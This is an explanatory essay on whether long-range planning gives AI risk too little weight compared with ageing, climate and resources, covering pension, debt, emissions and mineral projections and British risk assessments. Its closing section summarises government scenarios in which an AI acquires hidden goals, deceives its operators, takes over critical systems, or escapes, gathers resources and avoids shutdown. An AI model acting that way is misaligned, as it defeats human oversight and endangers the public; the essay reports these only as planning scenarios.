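# Does long-term planning give too little weight to information technology risks compared with climate, pensions and resources?

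## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

Governments plan half a century ahead for some problems and only a few years ahead for others. In July 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal watchdog, projected in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) that spending on the state pension would rise from 5 per cent of national income in 2030-31 to about 9 per cent in 2075-76. Three weeks earlier the Government Office for Science had published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five ways artificial intelligence (AI) might develop, for departments to test their policies against. All five scenarios end in 2030, almost exactly when the long-run assumptions behind the pension projection begin to apply. In the most extreme scenario, AI by then outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

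Some writers take contrasts like this one as a sign that societies devote too much of their planning to slow problems such as pensions, climate change and the supply of resources, and too little to information technology, above all AI. The contrast does not prove them right, because this field can change a lot in four years. The Government Office for Science cites figures showing that the length of software task that leading AI models can complete in about half of attempts rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

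### Terms

A long-horizon problem, such as global warming or a pension promise, is one whose main effects come decades after the decisions that shape them. Information technology risk is the possibility of large-scale harm from computing, software, networks and AI, including cyberattacks, mass displacement of workers and loss of human control. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

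A baseline projection calculates where current policies and trends lead. It is not a forecast, and the Office for Budget Responsibility is almost certain that some future government would act before debt followed its projected paths. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future. Scenarios are useful for testing plans and often have no probability attached; the Government Office for Science gives none for its five. British officials also separate chronic risks, which are slow and lasting pressures on a society, from acute risks, which are sudden events that call for an emergency response. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, with technology and cybersecurity among its themes, and complements a National Risk Register for acute risks. AI involves both kinds of risk, since job losses may build up over years and a cyberattack can happen overnight.

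A hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard rate of 2 per cent means a chance of about 18 per cent that the event happens within ten years. Lock-in is a change that later generations cannot reverse, or can reverse only with extreme difficulty.

These writers allege under-weighting, which means giving a problem less money, attention or modelling than its expected harm and tractability would justify. Expected harm is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, summed over the possible outcomes. A problem with a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 50 has an expected harm of 10 plus 5, or 15. Tractability is how much of a problem an extra unit of effort would remove.

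### Three readings

"Too little weight" can mean at least three things, and writers often slide from one to another.

- The absolute reading: AI gets too little money and attention, whatever other problems get.
- The relative reading: AI gets too little compared with climate, pensions and resources, given the expected harm from each and the scope for reducing it.
- The missing-variable reading: plans for the other problems describe a world that AI hardly changes, so those plans may be wrong on their own terms.

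Either reading can be true without the other. A country might underfund both AI safety research and flood defence, while the next pound would prevent more harm if spent on flood defence. The absolute reading would then be true and the relative reading false. Another government might fund AI safety up to the point where taxpayers would make better use of another pound, while spending heavily on a pension subsidy that achieves very little. AI safety would then be underfunded only relative to the subsidy.

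The missing-variable reading does not require AI to be dangerous, and its early form was optimistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that long-range forecasts underestimate technology because people assume a constant rate of change when the rate is rising. The economist Arnold Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, worked out what this would do to the public finances. If the pace of innovation doubles every decade, American productivity growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005 becomes 7 per cent in the next decade and 14 per cent in the decade to 2025, and average income rises from $35,000 to more than $250,000. That much wealth would leave worries about Social Security (the American state pension), foreign debt and global warming "trivialized".

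That did not happen, and Kling had not wanted anyone to count on it. Writing on Econlib (2003), he had called reform of Social Security and Medicare the safest course, in case the technology optimists proved wrong. A reader of that post pointed out that Social Security ties each new pension to past wages, so faster growth raises pension costs as well as revenue. By the reader's figures, doubling wage growth from 1.1 per cent a year would only cut the programme's 75-year deficit from 1.9 to about 0.8 per cent of payroll. Leaving a variable out of a plan does harm only to the extent that including it would change the plan's conclusion.

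Long-term planning does sometimes include AI. The Office for Budget Responsibility's baseline assumes that the efficiency with which Britain uses labour and capital will grow by 0.8 per cent a year at first and by 1 per cent later. It links the rise to a growing effect from AI and the fading effects of Brexit. The rise is only 0.2 percentage points, and AI accounts for only part of it, so the baseline is far from a scenario in which AI outperforms expert workers.

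### The rule for comparing causes

Testing the relative reading requires a rule for choosing between problems. The usual rule is that the next unit of spending should go where expected harm times tractability is highest, after allowing for diminishing returns. If *H* is the expected harm from a problem and *f*(*x*) is the share of it that spending *x* removes, the next unit removes about *H* × *f*′(*x*), where *f*′(*x*) is the slope of *f* at the present level of spending. The slope usually falls as spending rises, because people do the easy and obvious things first. A planner who keeps moving money to the problem with the highest *H* × *f*′(*x*) therefore ends up with the same value for every problem.

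Oehlsen (2024) describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy uses this idea of equalising marginal returns in its global health work, alongside a rougher test of a cause's importance, neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness matters because returns diminish, so cheap gains are more likely to remain where few people have worked. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) likewise compare options by benefit per unit of spending. Their benchmark for near-term good is antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, and it doesn't depend on the total number of malaria deaths.

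The next unit of spending can do less good on a larger problem than on a smaller one. In an invented example, each doubling of spending on problem A removes 10 per cent of its original harm, and each doubling on problem B removes 5 per cent.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 200 |
| Spending now | 100 | 2 |
| Share of harm removed per doubling | 10% | 5% |
| Harm removed by the next unit | 1.4 | 5.8 |

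Raising A's budget from 100 to 101 is about 1.4 per cent of a doubling. Each doubling prevents a tenth of A's harm of 1,000, so the extra unit prevents about 1.4. Raising B's budget from 2 to 3 is about 58 per cent of a doubling, and each doubling prevents a twentieth of B's harm of 200, so the extra unit prevents about 5.8. An extra unit of money therefore does about four times as much good in B, although A does five times the harm and responds better to each doubling. This advantage shrinks as B's budget grows. At about 10, an extra unit does equal good in either, and from then on A should have ten times B's funding, so very unequal budgets may be correct.

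The result is also fragile. If each doubling removed only 1 per cent of problem B, the next unit spent on B would remove 1.2, so it would be better spent on A. AI could be either problem. People who agree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be can still disagree about where to spend if they differ on how much harm another pound would prevent.

### From the singularity to the Ethics Centre

The claim grew out of discussion of a technological singularity, a point at which machines or enhanced people surpass humans in every intellectual respect and later events become impossible to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (2007) considered a future without one in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for a seminar series on long-term thinking. He still thought the singularity was the most likely future, barring catastrophe, and that it would make long-term thinking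 impractical. But if it never came, he said, planning beyond the next fifty years "could have great practical importance". In one scenario, programmers never learn to exploit ever-faster hardware, and large automation projects fail spectacularly. Environmental and resource threats remain, as does the threat of nuclear war. Plans for the 2060s then serve as insurance in case technology disappoints, which is how Kling had treated pension reform.

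In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) listed policy areas with long time horizons: climate change, national and international security, economic development, nuclear waste disposal, biodiversity, conservation of natural resources, population policy, and research funding. Pensions are not on the list, and computing is covered only through research funding. He wrote that arguments in these areas "often rely on implicit assumptions about the future of humanity", and his aim of making those assumptions explicit is the most general form of the missing-variable reading.

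Bostrom also compared the economic damage from warming with the gains from growth. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of warming for the British government, had put the damage from unchecked emissions at the equivalent of a permanent cut of 5 to 20 per cent in consumption per person. World output per person had grown by some 860 per cent over the twentieth century. If the twenty-first repeated that, people in 2100 would be 9.6 times as rich as in 2000 without warming, and about 7.7 times as rich with warming at the top of Stern's range. Bostrom therefore judged that other influences on growth would leave the economic effects of warming "completely swamped". This is a weak argument about priorities, because he himself called a loss of that size a huge harm, and growth from other sources makes it no cheaper to avoid. It better supports the missing-variable reading, since a wrong guess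 about technology could throw a plan for 2100 further off than a wrong guess about climate.

Bostrom's case for worrying more about technology rested on the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Humans have survived volcanoes and meteorites for tens of thousands of years, so he expected the worst dangers of this century to come from new things such as engineered viruses, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines. He thought scholars had given extinction too little attention, and counted about three serious books and one major paper on it in recent years. He acknowledged, however, that people who fear the worst are more likely to write such books. He also did not take an early singularity for granted. He argued that smarter machines would set off runaway progress only if their intelligence grew faster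 than the difficulty of further improvement. He also noted that Kurzweil's steep curves came from hand-picked fields, while the world economy took about twenty years to double.

The bluntest version of the claim came from Stuart Staniford, a computer scientist with a decade in technology start-ups, in *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis* (2010), on the website Resilience. The ">" in the title means both that the first problem's main impact falls later than the second's and that the first is the more fundamental threat to humanity. Financial crisis comes last because debts are promises, which people have renegotiated for centuries. A peak in oil supply, which Staniford expected by about 2030, is a physical limit without precedent, but people notice it quickly because the price jumps, and drivers start thinking about smaller cars the same week. Climate change gives people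 who burn fuel no such price signal, and both the climate and the energy system take decades to respond, so much of the damage is unavoidable by the time everyone agrees on the urgency.

Staniford ranked the singularity first mainly because of unemployment from automation, rather than hostile machines. Western societies are good at inventing things and proud of it, which helps with warming, since that calls for better grids and cheaper renewables. But invention also causes this unemployment, so on this problem, Staniford wrote, "innovation looks to me like the problem, not the solution". Firms buy technology because it is profitable, whatever its effect on general welfare, and a machine as capable as a worker would always displace the worker. Staniford plotted the share of men aged 25 to 54 in work, which had been falling in close to a straight line, and expected a true singularity to reduce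 employment to zero. That is thin evidence for a forecast to 2100, and Staniford admitted to little confidence in extending the line. Staniford also doubted Kurzweil's dates, since computer scientists then had no real idea how to reproduce the flexibility of human reasoning. The Resilience post ends by suggesting that solving the other three problems through more innovation would probably bring the singularity sooner.

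Later writers kept Staniford's order of seriousness but expected the technological risk sooner. In 2010 the singularity had ranked above warming partly because it was further off. A 2014 policy brief from Oxford pressed governments to take unprecedented technological risks more seriously. Greaves and MacAskill complained that politics essentially never looks centuries ahead, and named climate change and nuclear waste as the exceptions. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, warned that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, though Fortune (2023) also quotes Hinton as unwilling to "devalue" the climate threat.

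The danger described has also changed. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, written for Australia's Ethics Centre, Stéphane Chatonsky (2026), an investor in AI companies, calls job losses real and serious but puts loss of human control first, because nobody can reliably verify that a highly capable system shares its makers' intentions. Climate has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars and mandatory company disclosures, while AI, by Chatonsky's account, has a few underfunded safety institutes, voluntary commitments and a research community that would fit in a conference hall. Chatonsky proposes an AI panel modelled on the climate one, reporting perhaps every six months. Chatonsky's argument supports the absolute reading better than the relative one. Counting institutions doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve,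 and Chatonsky declines to choose between the two risks, treating climate as "the urgent certainty" and work on AI as a bet on preventing the worst irreversible outcome.

Defenders of present priorities can start from that word "certainty". Everyone who will draw a British state pension in 2075 is already alive, and scientists have measured warming for decades. The remedies are familiar, and delay makes them more expensive. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that holding debt at its 2030-31 level over the long run would take a permanent tightening of 3.8 per cent of national income from 2031-32, or 8 per cent if governments waited until the early 2050s. Forecasts of machine intelligence have a poor record by comparison. As Bostrom recounts, the statistician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000, and Vinge in 1993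 expected the means to build superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A fifty-year plan for AI might contain little that anyone could act on, so officials may do better to plan over shorter periods and revise often. A country that reforms its pensions also loses little if AI then makes everyone rich, whereas one that skips the reform has to find the money if that wealth never arrives.

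## How do governments plan for ageing, climate and scarce resources?

Defenders of present priorities argue that slow problems such as ageing, climate change and resource scarcity are certain, and they have a good case on ageing. Climate planners know the physics well but have to guess how much fuel people will burn. Resource planners have the worst record, because most forecasts of when a resource would run out have been wrong. Governments now worry more about interruptions to supply than about running out.

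### Ageing

Statistical agencies project populations with the cohort component method, which moves every age group forward one year at a time. The Office for National Statistics, which produces Britain's official projections, starts from its latest population estimate. For each year, as ONS (2026) explains, the statisticians then do the following:

1. Take the number of people at each age and add half of the year's net migrants.
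2. Apply the death rate for that age and subtract the deaths.
3. Add the other half of the migrants. Everyone left is now a year older.
4. Multiply the number of women at each childbearing age by the fertility rate for that age, subtract infant deaths, and enter the surviving babies at age zero.

If *P* people are aged 60, *M* is net migration over the year and *q* is the chance of dying during it, the number aged 61 a year later is roughly (*P* + *M*/2) × (1 − *q*) + *M*/2. With 800,000 people, 2,000 net migrants and a death rate of 0.7 per cent, the result is about 796,400. The statisticians repeat this calculation to project 100 years ahead, though they advise great caution with the later figures, especially for single ages more than 25 years ahead. They also publish variants with higher or lower fertility, migration and life expectancy, but don't attach probabilities to the projections.

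The most important result for pensions is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people above state pension age for every 1,000 of working age. In 2024 Britain had 12.4 million people of pensionable age and 44.3 million of working age, a ratio of 280. ONS projects 15.3 million and about 46.5 million in 2049, a ratio of 329, even though the pension age will have risen to 68 by then.

Under current law the pension age will still be 68 in 2060, so everyone who can draw a pension that year was born by 1992. People of working age will be those born between about 1993 and 2044, and roughly a third of those birth years are still to come. For example, an invented country of 1,000 people in 2060 has 160 people aged 68 or over, 440 aged 34 to 67, 210 aged 16 to 33, and 190 under 16. It therefore has 650 people of working age, including 210 who have not been born yet, and 246 people of pension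 age for every 1,000 of working age.

After 34 years, all the original pensioners have died, and 240 of the 440 have survived and are now pensioners. Of the 400 younger people, 390 are alive and now aged 34 to 67. Migration has added 50 people of working age, and births since the start have added another 180. The ratio is now 387 pensioners per 1,000 people of working age. The table varies one assumption at a time.

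| | Pensioners | Working age | Ratio per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 240 | 620 | 387 |
| Births a fifth lower | 240 | 584 | 411 |
| No net migration | 240 | 570 | 421 |
| A tenth more people survive to old age | 264 | 620 | 426 |

The ratio rises steeply in every row, and fewer births do not change the number of pensioners. For similar reasons, Conversable Economist's *Some Snapshots of the US Demographic Future* (2026) describes the American ratio for 2050 as "already baked into the cake".

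Projections of the older population can be wrong, because death rates and migration can change unexpectedly. In 1975 British statisticians projected how many people aged 60 or over the country would have in 2011, all of whom were already alive. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) found in *The evolution of population projections since 1955* that the projection was 2.6 million too low, an error of close to a fifth of the true number, which was about 14 million. The main reason was that official projections kept underestimating how long people would live.

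Population projections made between 1981 and 1994 also showed a significant rise in Britain's dependency ratio that did not happen. They underestimated the number of old people, but also the number of working-age migrants. The ONS finds that most past projections overestimated the ratio. The next rise looks more certain because the large generation born in the 1960s is now reaching pension age. The size of the rise still depends on migration, which official projections have underestimated since the 1970s.

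The Office for Budget Responsibility projects public spending and tax revenue by estimating what the state spends on an average person of each age and what it collects from them in tax, then multiplying by the projected number of people of that age. In its July 2026 baseline, the median age rises from 40 in 2025 to 49 in 2075. About a third of the projected rise in state pension costs comes from the "triple lock", a promise to raise the pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 per cent. If pensions only kept pace with earnings, they would eventually cost about 7 per cent of national income instead of 9.

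In the OBR's baseline, health spending rises from 8 to 13 per cent of national income, and ageing explains surprisingly little of the increase. Of the 2.5 per cent annual growth in real health spending, changes in the age and health of the population account for 0.4 percentage points and rising incomes for 1.2. The remaining 1 point or so covers other cost pressures, chiefly that productivity grows more slowly in hospitals than in the rest of the economy. Without those pressures, health spending would reach only about 9 per cent of national income. The OBR can therefore be fairly confident about how many 80-year-olds there will be, but much less so about the cost of treating them.

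In this baseline, public spending excluding debt interest rises from 40 to 49 per cent of national income, while revenue stays near 41 per cent. Debt is on a clearly unsustainable path by the late 2040s.

In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares budget projections for Congress that look ten and thirty years ahead. In its detailed ten-year baseline, federal debt rises from 101 per cent of national income in 2026 to 120 per cent in 2036 (CBO, 2026). Over thirty years, CBO projects that the number of people aged 25 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over will fall from 2.7 to 2.2 by 2056 (*The Demographic Outlook*, 2026). It projects that debt will reach 175 per cent of national income by then, up from 99 per cent in 2025, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*.

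Ageing pushes up Social Security and health costs in that projection, but rising interest payments add more to the deficit. The annual deficit before interest stays around 2 per cent of national income, while interest payments climb from 3.2 to 6.9 per cent. The debt projection is also much less stable than the population projection behind it. Within a year, CBO raised its debt estimate for 2055 from 156 to 172 per cent of national income, mainly because of a new tax law and higher interest rates.

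Social Security has the longest official horizon, at 75 years. Its trustees chose that period because it covers the remaining lifetime of almost everyone now in the programme. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), which runs to 2100, projects that costs will rise from about 15 per cent of taxable payroll in 2026 to just over 20 per cent in 2085. In its projections, the shortfall averages 4.42 per cent of payroll, and the combined reserves run out in 2034.

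### Climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, provides the common reference for climate planning. It assesses published research and does none of its own. In cycles of roughly six to eight years, hundreds of scientists work in three groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Government delegates then approve each summary line by line. The sixth cycle ended in 2023 and the seventh should finish around the end of the decade. This is slower than the six-monthly AI panel Chatonsky proposes, but governments find it hard to dispute a summary they have approved.

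An emissions pathway is a year-by-year account of how much greenhouse gas the world releases. Modellers build the main ones from the shared socioeconomic pathways, five storylines about how societies might develop this century. Each storyline comes with figures for population, education, urbanisation and income. Models of the energy system and land use convert these into emissions, and climate models convert the emissions into temperatures. In the scenario names, the first number identifies the storyline. The second is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gave these best estimates of warming above the level of 1850–1900:

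| Scenario | Storyline | Warming in 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Sustainable development, very rapid emission cuts | 1.4°C |
| SSP1-2.6 | Sustainable development, rapid cuts | 1.8°C |
| SSP2-4.5 | Past social and economic trends continue | 2.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 | Rival nations, little cooperation | 3.6°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Fast growth on fossil fuels | 4.4°C |

The IPCC attaches no probabilities to its five scenarios. Their best estimates of warming for 2021 to 2040 are all 1.5 or 1.6°C, because near-term warming, like the number of pensioners, depends mostly on what people have already done. By the end of the century, the highest and lowest scenarios differ by 3°C, and most of that gap depends on decisions nobody has yet made. The climate's response is also uncertain, and the IPCC's likely range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.5 to 4°C.

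Planners can derive an emissions target from a temperature limit because warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. At the present rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year, carbon dioxide adds nearly 0.2°C a decade, and it will keep adding to warming until net emissions reach zero. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world had a carbon budget of 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. That is little more than twelve years of emissions at the present rate, and later estimates of the remaining budget are smaller.

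Some governments have put climate targets into law. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 required an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050, and Parliament raised this to net zero in 2019. Ministers must set five-year carbon budgets about twelve years before each begins, on the advice of an independent Climate Change Committee. Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit new plans every five years, but they choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

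Because net zero is a legal target, the Office for Budget Responsibility also includes it in its fifty-year baseline projection of the public finances. In this projection, extra public investment starts at around half a per cent of national income and falls to zero after 2050. Revenue from the taxes that net zero affects falls from 1.6 to 0.5 per cent of national income, mostly because drivers of electric cars pay no fuel duty.

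### Resources

Resource planners have no data as firm as a birth register. Their basic measure is reserves, the part of known deposits that companies can extract profitably with present technology at present prices. Higher prices turn poor ore into reserves without any new discovery, and they also pay for exploration, recycling and the search for substitutes. The US Geological Survey put world copper reserves at about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since produced more than twice that amount, and reserves now stand at nearly a billion tonnes.

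The best-known long-range projection is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, scientists and officials. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, growth continued into the twenty-first century, then industry and population collapsed as resources became more expensive to extract.

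The book also had a table of how long particular minerals would last. If a reserve would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r*, it lasts only ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years. Oil would last 31 years at the 1970 rate of use, but only 20 if use grew at 3.9 per cent a year, and only 50 with that growth and five times the reserves. The arithmetic is correct and illustrates the effect of exponential growth, but the table failed as a guide to oil because both the growth rate and the reserves changed. Consumption grew far more slowly after the price shocks of the 1970s, and proved reserves are now more than three times the figure in the table, even after half a century of pumping.

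Defenders of the book reply that critics confuse the table with the model. The model's standard run placed the collapse well into this century, so the absence of one by 2000 does not refute it. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, a sustainability researcher, compared World3 with later data. The closest matches were a scenario with twice the original resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, in which growth levels off more gently. This is weak support for the model, because the scenarios differ little during the growth phase and the data cover little beyond it.

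The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep resources cheap, and in 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich accepted a bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If their prices rose faster than inflation over ten years, Simon would pay the difference; otherwise Ehrlich's side would. All five fell in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. Simon was also lucky with the dates, so the bet settles less than people often assume. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran it in 2010 for every ten-year period from 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

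Peak oil went through a similar cycle. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil output would peak between 1965 and 1970. It did peak in 1970, and his method became highly regarded. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, and by 2018 American output had passed the old record. Staniford expected world output to peak by about 2030, which is still a few years away. The world used about 88 million barrels a day when he wrote in 2010 and about 104 million in 2025. If a peak does come near 2030, the cause may well be falling demand rather than the mechanism Staniford expected. In late 2025 the International Energy Agency published a scenario in which oil use peaks around 2030 as electric cars spread, and another, assuming only the policies already in force, in which it keeps growing to 113 million barrels a day in 2050.

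Governments have since turned their attention to critical minerals, which are very important to the economy and have supplies that are easy to disrupt. Most official lists include lithium, cobalt, graphite and the rare earths. Governments worry about who controls these materials. Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but Chinese firms do about 90 per cent of the refining. When China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, carmakers including Ford and Suzuki halted some production within weeks.

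Plans for these minerals cover a much shorter period than pension plans. A 2024 European Union law sets goals for 2030, one of which is that no single country outside the EU should supply more than 65 per cent of any strategic raw material. A new mine typically takes more than fifteen years from discovery to first output, so most of the supply for 2030 has to come from deposits that companies found long ago. Replacing a mineral can be quicker than opening a new mine. After cobalt prices spiked in 2018, battery makers turned to a cobalt-free chemistry based on iron and phosphate, which had nearly half of the world market for electric vehicle batteries by 2024.

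### Shared strengths, and where planners still went wrong

Ageing and climate suit long-range planning for much the same reasons. Officials can measure how many people there are at each age and how much carbon dioxide is in the air, and both change slowly. Experts in different countries use broadly the same models, so they argue about inputs more than about method. A minister is also responsible for the result. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions handles pensions, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero handles emissions. Resources fit this pattern less well, because reserves respond to price and a foreign government can suddenly cut off supply. The useful tools for resources are closer to those of emergency planning. For example, members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports.

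Planners have still got fertility wrong. In the 1960s British statisticians assumed that the baby boom would continue, and their 1965 projection overestimated the population 25 years later by 9.5 million. Later projections usually assumed that the birth rate would recover within a few years. Instead it fell from 1.91 children per woman in 2012 to 1.40 in 2024. The Office for National Statistics has lowered its assumption in each recent projection and now uses a long-term rate of 1.42. The latest cut and lower expected migration brought the projected peak of Britain's population forward from 2096 to 2054.

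American projections have changed just as quickly. In its projections for 2024 to 2054, CBO expected deaths to exceed births by 2040. Two years later, it expected this to happen in 2030. CBO now assumes that fertility will settle at about 1.53 births per woman. The Social Security trustees are more optimistic, although they cut their long-run assumption from 1.90 to 1.75 in 2026. The actual rate was about 1.59 in 2025, so they still expect a recovery by 2045, as the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) points out. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Social Security’s Financial Outlook* (2026) calls the cut "long-overdue". The cut was the largest reason the programme's 75-year shortfall grew from 3.82 to 4.42 per cent of payroll in one year.

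In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations (2024) projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and that there will be 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it expected a decade earlier. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent ten years before. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak in 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

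Errors in birth forecasts take at least sixteen years to affect the size of the workforce, and they don't all make the public finances worse. In an Office for Budget Responsibility scenario with more births and fewer deaths, debt in 2075 was higher than in the baseline by around 40 per cent of national income. Extra children need schooling before they pay tax, and people who live longer draw more pension and health care. US Social Security doesn't pay for schools, so lower fertility more clearly worsens its finances.

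Climate modellers have also made mistakes. For years many researchers treated the highest emissions pathway as "business as usual". The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in 2020 that this pathway required a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. The International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power in its central projections. Both errors made future emissions look higher than they do now. Even so, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the policies then in force would lead to warming of about 2.8°C by 2100, far above the limits governments agreed in Paris.

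Good forecasts have not reliably led to early action on pensions either. The Social Security trustees report every year and have warned for decades of a shortfall in the 2030s. Congress last passed a major reform of the programme in 1983, a few months before the old-age fund would have run out of money.

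## Where does AI stand in official risk assessments and budgets?

AI now appears in the main British, American and European risk assessments, usually alongside climate change, so it's hard to argue that officials have overlooked it. Budgets matter too, because governments can foresee a problem for decades and still do little about it, as American pensions show. Public spending on AI safety is tiny compared with spending on pensions or climate, but these totals measure such different things that the gap alone can't show whether AI gets too little.

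### Britain's list of chronic risks

The UK Government published its *Chronic risks analysis* on 8 July 2025. It was the first British assessment specifically of medium- and long-term risks. The 26 risks it covers include AI, climate change, demographic change and competition for critical minerals.

For an acute risk such as a flood, officials usually estimate how likely a serious case is and how much damage it would do. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science thought this would work less well for chronic risks, which last for decades and affect one another. They used a different method:

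1. They chose the risks by consulting departments and outside experts.
2. They reviewed the published evidence on each risk and asked officials and academics to challenge their reading of it.
3. They explored how each risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or holding workshops where none existed.
4. They mapped which risks make other risks better or worse.

The result is a set of short entries in a common format, grouped by theme and without probabilities. The entries on AI, climate change, demographic change and plant pests are each four pages long. Being on the list shows that officials take a risk seriously, but not that they think it matters more than another listed risk.

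| Entry | Main harms | Dated figure for the future | Examples of current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Biased decisions, fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation, job losses | None | AI Security Institute, Laboratory for AI Security Research |
| Climate change | Floods, heatwaves, damage to farming and fisheries | 1.5°C of warming in the early 2030s | Net zero by 2050, flood defences |
| Demographic change | Higher care and health costs, fewer workers per pensioner | 22% of people over 65 in 2032, up from 19% in 2022 | Employment reform, health screening, skilled migration |
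| Critical minerals | Shortages, price spikes, dependence on a few countries | Clean-energy demand four times higher by 2040 on a path to net zero | Minerals intelligence centre, recycling |

The AI entry is the only one of the four with no dated outlook. It divides the future into "short-term trajectories" and "longer-term uncertainties", with no date separating them. The demographic entry's projection stops in 2032, decades before the official population projections end.

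The main trend in the AI entry is that the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months. That probably overstates the growth rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, has estimated growth of four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months.

A more serious gap is that the AI entry doesn't mention loss of human control, the danger Chatonsky put first. It covers misuse, bias, unemployment and a possible arms race between countries. The guidance for users of the analysis may encourage similar gaps. It asks them to combine several risks into a scenario and follow the consequences for 20 years or more, but it also warns against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and suggests steering the discussion away from either extreme. Much of the expected harm from AI may come from extreme outcomes, so a workshop that avoids extremes could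 miss most of it, though the advice is sensible for most other risks. The guidance does tell groups not to reject anything as too improbable at the start.

The map of connections between risks is the closest thing to a ranking. Hostile acts by foreign states have the most direct links to other risks, and terrorism, cyber security and climate change tie for second. The UK Government does not name AI among the most connected risks. The number of links is a poor measure of importance, because ten links to minor problems count for more than one link to a catastrophe. One of AI's links is to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, because advanced AI might help someone design a bioweapon. This link counts the same as the one for AI making fraud more convincing.

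Timing is another weakness. In its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2025) says officials now update the assessment of acute risks several times a year. Ministers have promised a new analysis of chronic risks only before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. That is soon enough for ageing, which changes little in four years, but slow for AI, whose abilities can change greatly in two. The acute assessment will cover some of AI's risks because it includes cyberattacks, but slower effects on jobs and control belong in the chronic analysis.

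### Five versions of 2030

The Government Office for Science covered AI in far more depth in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it published eleven months later. It worked on the scenarios with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

For the first version, in 2023, the team picked five major uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 possible combinations. They discarded the ones that made no sense, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five most varied and informative. In the 2026 update, the team separated job losses from adoption, which made six uncertainties, and rewrote all the scenarios. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

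| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Spread of access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Job displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A high security score means that AI systems mostly do what their operators intend and that defenders contain most attacks. A capability score of 1 still means systems much more capable than those of mid-2026.

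In Slow Burn, AI adds little to economic growth and mostly threatens junior and routine jobs. In Transformation Economy, the systems are generally safe, but unemployment rises to recession levels and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, humans lose control of the leading system, which acquires hidden goals during training, deceives its operators and takes over critical systems. Its developers dismiss the warning signs because they are racing rivals.

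In Open Frontier, AI causes serious trouble without being extremely capable. Progress slows, as in Slow Burn, but powerful models that anyone can download and modify become common. Criminals and hostile states use them for frequent attacks, and some AI systems escape their operators, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The two scenarios differ mostly in who has access to AI and how well people defend against it, and governments can influence both.

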